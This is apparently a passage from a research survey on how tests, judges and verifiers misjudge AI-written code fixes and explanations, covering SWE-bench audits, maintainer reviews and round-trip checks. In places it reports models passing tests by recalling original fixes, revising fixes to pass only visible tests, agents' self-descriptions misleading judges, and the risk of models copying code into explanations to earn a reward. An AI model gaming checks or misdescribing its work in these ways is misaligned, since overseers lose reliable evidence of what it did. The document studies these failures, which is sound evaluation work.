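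Wang and colleagues took more care over uncertain cases in their study of 877 passing fixes from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all of each project's tests, and 68 of the fixes (7.8%) failed. They then had a model write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each fix and the original pull request. These tests showed differences for 260 fixes. They examined 77 of these fixes by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

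From these results, they estimate that 11% of the passing fixes were wrong, counting only the fixes they were sure about. If all the uncertain ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Yu and colleagues' figures of 15% and 20% fall within that range, although they come from different fixes.

### OpenAI's audit of the strict tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It had chosen tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

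| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The Pylint task belongs in the first row. In a task from the second row, the original pull request fixed three problems with a SymPy function. The benchmark's task description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

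The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model kept failing, and these are more likely to have unfair tests. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed, and the other 362 may contain flaws too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. The audit provides little evidence about loose tests, because they make tasks easier to pass and so less likely to be in the sample.

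A model can pass an unfairly strict test if it can reproduce the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. On such tasks, a pass may be better evidence that a fix resembles the original than that it works.

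### Would maintainers merge the fixes?

The most direct comparison with human review is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

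METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix, though the maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised the original. They knew that the fixes had passed an automated grader, but could not run the project's usual automatic checks. METR also asked them not to penalise a fix for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

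For a human baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the original fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some of this disagreement probably reflects taste and changing standards, but developers also disagree about whether code is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which five developers judged whether each of 189 AI-written or automatically generated fixes was correct, and all five agreed on only 118.

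METR divided the merge rates by 68% to allow for this strictness. The adjusted merge rate for the models' fixes was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average and wrote a mergeable fix for about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI fixes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

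The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and newer models may also do better.

### Wrong behaviour and poor style

The share of fixes that maintainers rejected is not the tests' false acceptance rate. METR asked them to give one of three main reasons for each rejection:

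| Reason | Does it contradict the test result? |
|---|---|
| The fix doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Yes |
| The fix breaks other code | Yes |
| The code is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or is otherwise poor | No |

If a maintainer rejects a working fix because it is badly written, the test result is still correct about the fix's behaviour. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so style doesn't explain all of them.

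Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing fixes also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. A correction for loose tests that worked for one model might therefore be wrong for another.

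Poor style can cause wrong behaviour later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that required sending every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The output looks the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the warning will be split in two. The project's maintainer considered this a reason to reject the fix, though no test of the current output could detect the problem.

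METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Its reviewers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a failed fix for only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the sample was small and METR did not choose it at random. Many fixes that fail unfair tests may also be wrong.

### When strict filters discard good training data

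Developers also use tests to choose the code that models are trained on. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studies a common procedure in which a model writes both solutions to programming problems and tests for them. Developers then train another model only on the solutions that pass every test. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different selections of 70,000 solutions, keeping the rest of the training data the same.

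In most of the programming languages studied, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests gave better results than requiring them to pass every test. The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On a difficult benchmark called LBPP, lowering the requirement to 70% raised the score by about one point when the tests targeted edge cases, but lowered it by half a point when the tests were simple. A wrong solution may fail only one of several simple tests, so it passes under a lower requirement.

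They also replaced the tests with a model judge, either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose a solution to each problem. Training on either judge's choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the edge-case tests, and better than training on solutions that passed the simple tests. Only about a third of each judge's choices were also selected using the edge-case tests. Nechnech and colleagues found that a judge's labels made training worse, but their tests took the expected outputs from a working reference program, so those tests were probably much more accurate.

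To find out why strict filters did badly, Gureja and colleagues had human experts review the simple tests for 300 Python solutions, of which 200 had passed and 100 had failed. The experts considered only 21% of the tests both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but missing important cases. The experts then wrote their own tests, and 49% of the solutions that had failed the original tests passed the junior experts' tests.

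The two kinds of tests agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07. If that figure covers the same 300 solutions and the same expert tests, about 57% of the solutions that passed the original tests also passed the experts' tests. In that case, a solution the filter discarded was almost as likely to be good as one it kept.

Requiring a perfect score also lets small faults in the tests add up, much as LeanSide's small error rate per step did over a whole proof. If each of five tests independently fails 10% of correct solutions, 59% of correct solutions pass all five and 92% pass at least four.

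When Gureja and colleagues tightened their filter by requiring solutions to pass more tests, the share of hard problems in the training data fell. In a separate experiment, a model trained mostly on harder problems scored about six points higher than one trained mostly on easier ones. Looser filters and model judges may therefore have helped by keeping hard problems as well as by recognising more correct solutions.

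Correctness still mattered. A model trained on solutions that passed most of their tests scored three points higher than one trained on solutions to the same problems that failed nearly all of their tests.

### What a verifier learns from these labels

A verifier trained on test results learns to predict whether code will pass, even when the tests are wrong. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads an agent's whole attempt at a task and estimates the probability that it succeeded. They labelled the training data using tests that fail before a fix and pass after it, then measured the verifier against SWE-bench Verified's tests. The training and evaluation tests come from different projects, but they are of a similar kind and probably miss similar errors.

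Even a verifier perfectly calibrated to test results would give the wrong probability that a fix is right. A fix it scores at 0.9 has a 90% chance of passing the tests, but if a fifth of passing fixes are wrong, the chance that it both passes and is right is about 72%.

Loose tests are likely to do the most lasting damage. They often omit edge cases, so a verifier can learn to accept incomplete fixes. Strict tests fail some correct fixes over details that a verifier usually can't predict from the issue and the fix alone, such as the need for a function called `get_annotation`. These failures add noise to the training labels, unless the verifier has memorised the original fix and learns to favour code that resembles it.

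Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 fixes pass the tests, but 100 of those are wrong. The other 400 fail, but 40 of those are right. One verifier has learned to predict the test results perfectly, while another always judges correctly whether a fix is right.

| Verifier | Agreement with the tests | True accuracy | Wrong fixes accepted | Right fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the tests | 100% | 86% | 100 of 460 | 40 of 540 |
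| Judges the behaviour | 86% | 100% | 0 of 460 | 0 of 540 |

Anyone who chose the verifier that agrees more with the tests would choose the worse one. The first verifier never disagrees with the tests, so having people review only the disagreements wouldn't reveal its errors. To find errors that the verifier and the tests share, people also have to review a sample of the fixes that both accept, and some that both reject. Measuring a judge only against executed tests, as *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) does, can't reveal these errors.

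### Better tests and repeated audits

The simplest remedy is to add tests, as Yu and colleagues did, and then check that they accept valid alternatives to the original fix. The new tests become weaker evidence once a model has used them to revise its work. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its fixes using model-written tests:

| | Before revision | After revision |
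|---|---|---|
| Passed the model-written tests | 229 | 251 |
| Of those, also passed the hidden tests | 179 | 187 |
| Of those, failed the hidden tests | 50 | 64 |

Revision produced eight more fixes that passed both sets of tests, but also 14 more that passed only the tests the model had used. Keeping some tests hidden until the end makes it possible to tell the two groups apart.

Human audits help too, but one round isn't enough. Three experts audited each task to create SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found at least 82 flawed tasks in it. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

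In that audit, AI agents searched for flaws and a researcher made the final decisions, while five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task. The agent-assisted review counted 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers 249. The two reviews differed most on loose tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. An audit that relies mostly on AI agents could therefore miss many of the faults that would train a verifier to accept incomplete fixes.

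### Combining tests with a judge

Tests and judges make different mistakes, so using both can work better than either alone. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a model make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and tried different ways to choose one. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks. Choosing with either model-written tests or a trained judge raised this to about 42% or 43%, and combining the two raised it to 51%. The tests often failed to separate good fixes from bad ones, while the agent's description of its own work could mislead the judge.

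A judge can also add information during training. Shum and colleagues found that adding their verifier's scores to rewards from executed tests raised a model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by three percentage points.

SWE-bench's own tests measure both of these gains, so a judge gets no credit for rejecting a wrong fix that the tests accept. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. One model explored a project and wrote a checklist for each task, and another marked fixes against the checklist without running them. When a fix passed the tests but scored badly on the checklist, 54% of the objections were useful, for example because the fix missed an edge case or the real cause of the bug. The other 46% were not useful, often because the checklist demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 made these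 classifications, so human reviewers should check them before anyone relies on the exact split.

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, combines all three remedies. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and tested their own grading by trying to get wrong solutions accepted and valid alternatives rejected. To avoid problems like the one in the Pylint task, a model adapts the tests, before they run, to the names a solution uses. Another model reviews code quality. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-bench Pro, though elsewhere in their announcement they apply that figure only to false acceptances.

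A fix can fail FrontierCode for its style alone, as in the example of the long warning. That suits a benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a fix, but it would make the overall result a poor label for training a verifier to judge behaviour. FrontierCode grades each requirement separately, so researchers could train on only the behavioural results.

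## Code explanations trained to agree with automatic checks

Running a program does not test the prose that describes it. If a model writes a working sort function and describes it as a search, the function still passes every test. The mistake matters when a reviewer or a model judge relies on the explanation. In the R2E-Gym experiments, for example, an agent's description of its own work could mislead the judge.

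In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to train a model to write explanations that carry the same information as an automatic check, using Lean proofs, code and other material. A simple classifier could predict the correct verdict from the model's internal state, but in the code experiment the explanations were still wrong.

### The added training loss

Each training example has an input, such as a piece of code, followed by a prose explanation and a short claim in a fixed format, such as "time O(*n*²)". A checker supplies the correct value for the claim.

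As the model processes the text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, the token's hidden state. The researchers average these hidden states over the explanation and pass the result to a linear classifier, which predicts the checker's verdict. Training minimises

*L* = *L*(text) + *λ*₁*L*(claim) + *λ*₂*L*(consistency).

*L*(text) is low when the model predicts each next token of the training text well, and *L*(claim) is low when it gets the claim right. *L*(consistency) is low when the classifier predicts the verdict correctly from the explanation's hidden states. The two *λ* values weight the added losses. The formula does not measure whether the explanation is true.

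### From chance to 100% on Lean proofs

For the Lean experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 training examples from six simple theorem templates. Nearly half of the proofs contain a planted fault, as in this one:

```lean
example (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.mul_comm a b
```

Lean rejects the proof because `Nat.mul_comm` is about multiplication, and the accompanying explanation points this out. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and tested it on 200 further examples:

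| Training | Right verdict read from hidden states | Right verdict written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss only | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Consistency loss on the explanation | 100% | 64.0% |
| Consistency loss on the proof | 100% | 91.5% |
| Consistency loss on the whole text | 100% | 99.0% |

The classifier's 100% score on explanations is weak evidence that it can check mathematics. The explanations come from a few dozen stock sentences, each written for either a valid proof or a particular kind of fault, so the classifier can get every verdict right by recognising the sentences.

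The last column shows that, with the consistency loss on the explanation, the model wrote the right verdict only 64% of the time, even though its hidden states always revealed it.

### What swapping and patching can show

In the swap test, the researchers paired valid proofs with explanations describing a fault, and faulty proofs with approving explanations. One classifier had been trained on explanations and the other on proofs, and each one's verdict always matched the kind of text it was trained on.

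This shows which text each classifier depends on. It also shows that a classifier can agree with Lean on every ordinary test example and still be useless for verifying proofs. The classifier trained on explanations will accept a broken proof if a confident explanation accompanies it.

Patching tests whether the hidden states influence the model's own claim. It involves saving the hidden states from one explanation, inserting them while the model processes another, and checking whether the claim changes to match the first. On an artificial task with eight possible claims and a two-layer model, patching after the first layer changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases when the model was trained with the consistency loss, and in 31% without it.

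That is good evidence of cause and effect in the artificial task, but the Lean results are less clear. Patching strongly affected the added classifier, but its effect on the written verdict was about the same in models trained with or without the consistency loss. Neither test can show that an explanation is true, since a false explanation can also influence a claim.

### Right claims beside wrong explanations

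In the code experiment, the model has to state up to twelve properties of a program, including its time complexity, the type of algorithm and whether it changes its input. *Decodable but Not Faithful* discusses code execution as a possible checker, but the labels in this experiment come from the templates that generated the programs. The template for selection sort, for example, has the label O(*n*²). The paper doesn't describe running the programs.

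With the consistency loss, the classifiers predicted the labels from the explanation's hidden states with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without it. The gain was largest for detailed properties. Accuracy on the type of algorithm rose from 13.4% to 99.0%, while accuracy on whether the program changes its input rose from 77.4% to 98.8%.

The explanations were fluent but described the wrong programs. For selection sort, the model correctly claimed O(*n*²) time, but its prose explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time as O(*n*). It described a test for prime numbers as a binary search. The prose gave the right time complexity in about 18% of the cases reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

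The main reason is probably the training data. The researchers deliberately trained the model on programs paired with explanations of other programs, so it learned to write mismatched explanations. They acknowledge this, but argue that the result still shows a structural problem because the consistency loss could not correct the prose. Raising the loss's weight from 1 to 10,000 made no difference because the loss had fallen almost to zero within the first pass through the data.

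This supports only the conclusion that making a verdict readable from hidden states does not by itself undo the effects of bad training text. It does not show whether the method would also produce false explanations when trained on correct ones. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the correct explanations that the templates also generate.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar gap when one model described another's internal state in words. Extra training made chosen facts reliably readable by a classifier, but the descriptions conveyed them only partly.

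The models in *Decodable but Not Faithful* were also very small. A pretrained GPT-2 did no better than an untrained copy with the same design, and the researchers conclude from this that the gap is not due to limited capacity. But both copies have only 124 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Templated text probably also made the classifiers' task easier. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with more natural language, a classifier that could read only the evidence chose the correct label out of three about 44% of the time.

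### Testing what an explanation says

A more direct approach is to derive something from the explanation that a computer can run. Here is a five-line function with two tests:

```python
def find(xs, target):
    for i in reversed(range(len(xs))):
        if xs[i] == target:
            return i
    return -1

assert find([4, 7, 9], 7) == 1
assert find([4, 7, 9], 5) == -1
```

The function searches from the end of the list, so it returns the index of the last match. Suppose one model wrongly explains it as "returns the index of the first item equal to `target`, or −1 if there is none". Another writes "returns the index of the last item equal to `target`", which is right but doesn't mention what happens when there is no match.

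A simple check is to have a model predict the function's output from the explanation alone, then run the function. For the list 7, 4, 7 and the target 7, the model should predict 0 from the "first item" explanation and 2 from the "last item" explanation. The function returns 2, so the "first item" explanation fails. The choice of inputs matters because for the list 4, 7, 9 and the same target, both explanations lead to 1 and the check can't distinguish them.

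Another option is to turn the explanation into a condition that must hold for every input. The "first item" explanation could become:

```python
i = find(xs, target)
if target in xs:
    assert xs[i] == target
    assert target not in xs[:i]
```

The last line requires that no earlier item equals the target. For the list 7, 4, 7, the function returns 2, but index 0 also holds a 7, so the condition fails. For the "last item" explanation, that line would instead be `assert target not in xs[i+1:]`, which always holds. A program can test such a condition on thousands of generated inputs without anyone predicting the outputs.

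Conditions test only the claims in an explanation, so the "last item" explanation isn't penalized for leaving out the −1. But "returns a whole number" would also pass, although it explains almost nothing.

A condition can also misstate the explanation, just as a Lean statement can differ from the original theorem. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check that compares the condition with the explanation clause by clause in both directions, using the surrounding code for context. Having a programmer approve each condition may not be enough, judging by the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

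### Rebuilding the program from its explanation

The most demanding check gives the explanation to a second model that has not seen the original code. That model writes a new program, which then has to pass the original tests. The two explanations of `find` might give these results:

| Explanation | Rebuilt program's result for 7 | Result for 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match, or −1 (wrong) | 1 | −1 | Pass |
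| Last match (right) | 1 | `None` | Fail |

The wrong explanation passes because neither test uses a list with a repeated item. Similar gaps in the tests let faulty fixes pass SWE-bench. Here, adding a test with the list 7, 4, 7 would catch the mistake. Even better tests would miss some errors, though. An explanation that wrongly added "in constant time" could still pass, because the tests compare outputs and not running times.

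The right explanation fails because it doesn't specify −1, and a Python function returns `None` by default when it finds nothing to return. Whether the explanation should fail depends on its purpose. It would probably satisfy someone who wants to know what the function is for, but not a programmer who has to replace the function.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) introduced the rebuilding test to compare models without human labels. A model describes a piece of code several times, then rebuilds the code from each description. The round-trip score is the share of rebuilt versions that pass the tests.

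In one example, the code removes the oldest item from a count once a sliding window is full. Of the three descriptions, one left out the condition that the window must be full, and another was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the third passed, so the score was 1/3.

A rebuilt program can also pass without help from the description. A model that saw only the name `find` and its arguments might write the familiar version, which returns the first match or −1, and pass both tests above. Allamanis and colleagues therefore measure a description's "lift":

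lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with an uninformative one.

On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2 had a round-trip score of 18.9%, but it would have passed 15.2% of the time with no real description, so the lift was only 3.7 points.

Across seven models, round-trip scores on HumanEval correlated at 0.96 with the models' usual scores for writing code. This suggests the test ranks models well, but not that a pass reliably identifies a correct explanation.

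The round trip changes programs often enough that *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses it to generate altered versions of programs on purpose.

### How often these checks agree with people

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, compared the rebuilding test with human grades on 6,380 explanations by students in an introductory programming course. GPT-4 wrote a function from each explanation, and the explanation passed if the function passed the instructor's tests. Cohen's kappa between the test and the human grades was 0.58. In most disagreements, the test passed an explanation that the graders failed.

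Many of these disagreements were about style. The graders required a description of the function's overall purpose, so they rejected "the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list" for a function that computes an average. That explanation is accurate, and code written from it works. The kappa therefore probably understates how well the test identifies accurate explanations.

The test also rejected some explanations that the graders accepted. One function returned the part of a string between two markers, which were stored in the variables `y` and `z`. When a student wrote that the function returns the substring between y and z, GPT-4 looked for the letters "y" and "z".

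*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) replaced the fixed tests with automatically generated inputs and scored each summary by how often the original and rebuilt functions gave the same output. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of summaries and agreed on which was more correct in 84. SONAR gave that summary the higher score in 96% of the 84 pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, scoring the summaries without running any code, did so in 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%.

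Ties may explain part of the gap between SONAR and the two judges. Each judge scored one summary at a time from 0 to 1, and the study counted equal scores for both summaries as a miss. Ties were common when Jiang and colleagues had judges score code this way, but Dristi and Dwyer do not report how many occurred. Dropping the 16 pairs without a clear preference made the task easier for every method.

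Predicted outputs and rebuilt code seem to measure related things. In another experiment, models read only a function's signature and summary and wrote ten assertions about its behaviour. They tended to write more successful assertions when the summary had a higher SONAR correctness score, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on documentation from real Java projects. They found 71 false descriptions that developers had later corrected, and paired each with its corrected version. In one, the documentation said that the function `startsWithAny` ignored capitalization, but the function was case-sensitive.

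CASCADE has a model write tests from the documentation and runs them on the existing code. For example, a test might assert that "HELLO world!" starts with "hell", but the existing function returns false. Because the test itself could be wrong, the model also writes a new function from the documentation. CASCADE reports a mismatch between the documentation and the existing code only if some test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

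The published results imply these error rates for judging the descriptions:

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked whether there is an inconsistency | 46% | 42% | 56% |
| Generated tests only | 41% | 37% | 61% |
| CASCADE, with rebuilt code | 79% | 3% | 59% |

Adding the rebuilt code cut the false alarms from 27 to 2, but it also cut the number of wrong descriptions found from 41 to 15. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the extra step mainly made the method less likely to report an error. Kiecker and colleagues wanted this because developers tend to ignore tools that raise many false alarms. Even so, when one description in ten was wrong, only 39% of CASCADE's reports were right.

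A pass from CASCADE is weak evidence that a description is correct. If the generated tests still don't compile after three repair attempts, CASCADE reports no mismatch, even though it hasn't checked the description. Counting these cases as inconclusive would make its coverage clear. All three methods in the table used GPT-4.1 mini, and a newer model would probably write better tests.

*METAMON* (2025) works the other way round. It records a program's behaviour in generated tests, then uses a model to check whether the documentation agrees with them. Its reported precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48, so it missed about half of the mismatches. METAMON and CASCADE were evaluated on different data, so these figures don't show which is better.

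Running code seems important to the round trip's success. When the trip starts from a Lean statement and goes through English, a model has to compare two pieces of text at the end. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on hand-labelled Lean statements in which this kind of round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for the other method.

Judges that don't run code can still be useful. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a model judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 to 0.84. *ReFEree* (2026) judges a summary one segment at a time, so it can identify the false part. A failed rebuild shows only that there was an error somewhere in the explanation or in the second model's reading of it.

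### Using the checks as training rewards

Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest replacing the consistency loss with reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards the claims that the model writes. This would act directly on the model's output, but the reward must also depend on the prose explanation. Their selection sort example had correct claims beside a false explanation, so it would receive the full reward if only the claims were checked.

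Rebuilding the program would provide such a reward, but a model could earn it by copying the code into the explanation. Allamanis and colleagues warn that this could arise naturally if developers trained on the round-trip score, and they limited descriptions to 128 characters in their tests. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) measures description length relative to the code for the same reason. Less obvious copying could also be a problem. Dristi and Dwyer found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often listed a function's steps, which helped its correctness score but made its summaries less abstract.

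Rewarding explanations for how well a program can be rebuilt from them could also leave false details in place. Dingeto studied explanations of a model's internal state that scored well on reconstructing that state, and found that the reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of their specific claims. Changing one of the other claims to something false would often not lower the score. The same could happen with code whenever a false statement doesn't affect the rebuilt program's outputs.

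Executable conditions would catch some of these false details, but used alone they would reward vague explanations. A combined reward could require that every testable statement is true and that a separate model can rebuild the program from a short explanation. None of these studies trained a model that way, so we don't know how well it would work. A fair test would use human-graded explanations kept out of training.
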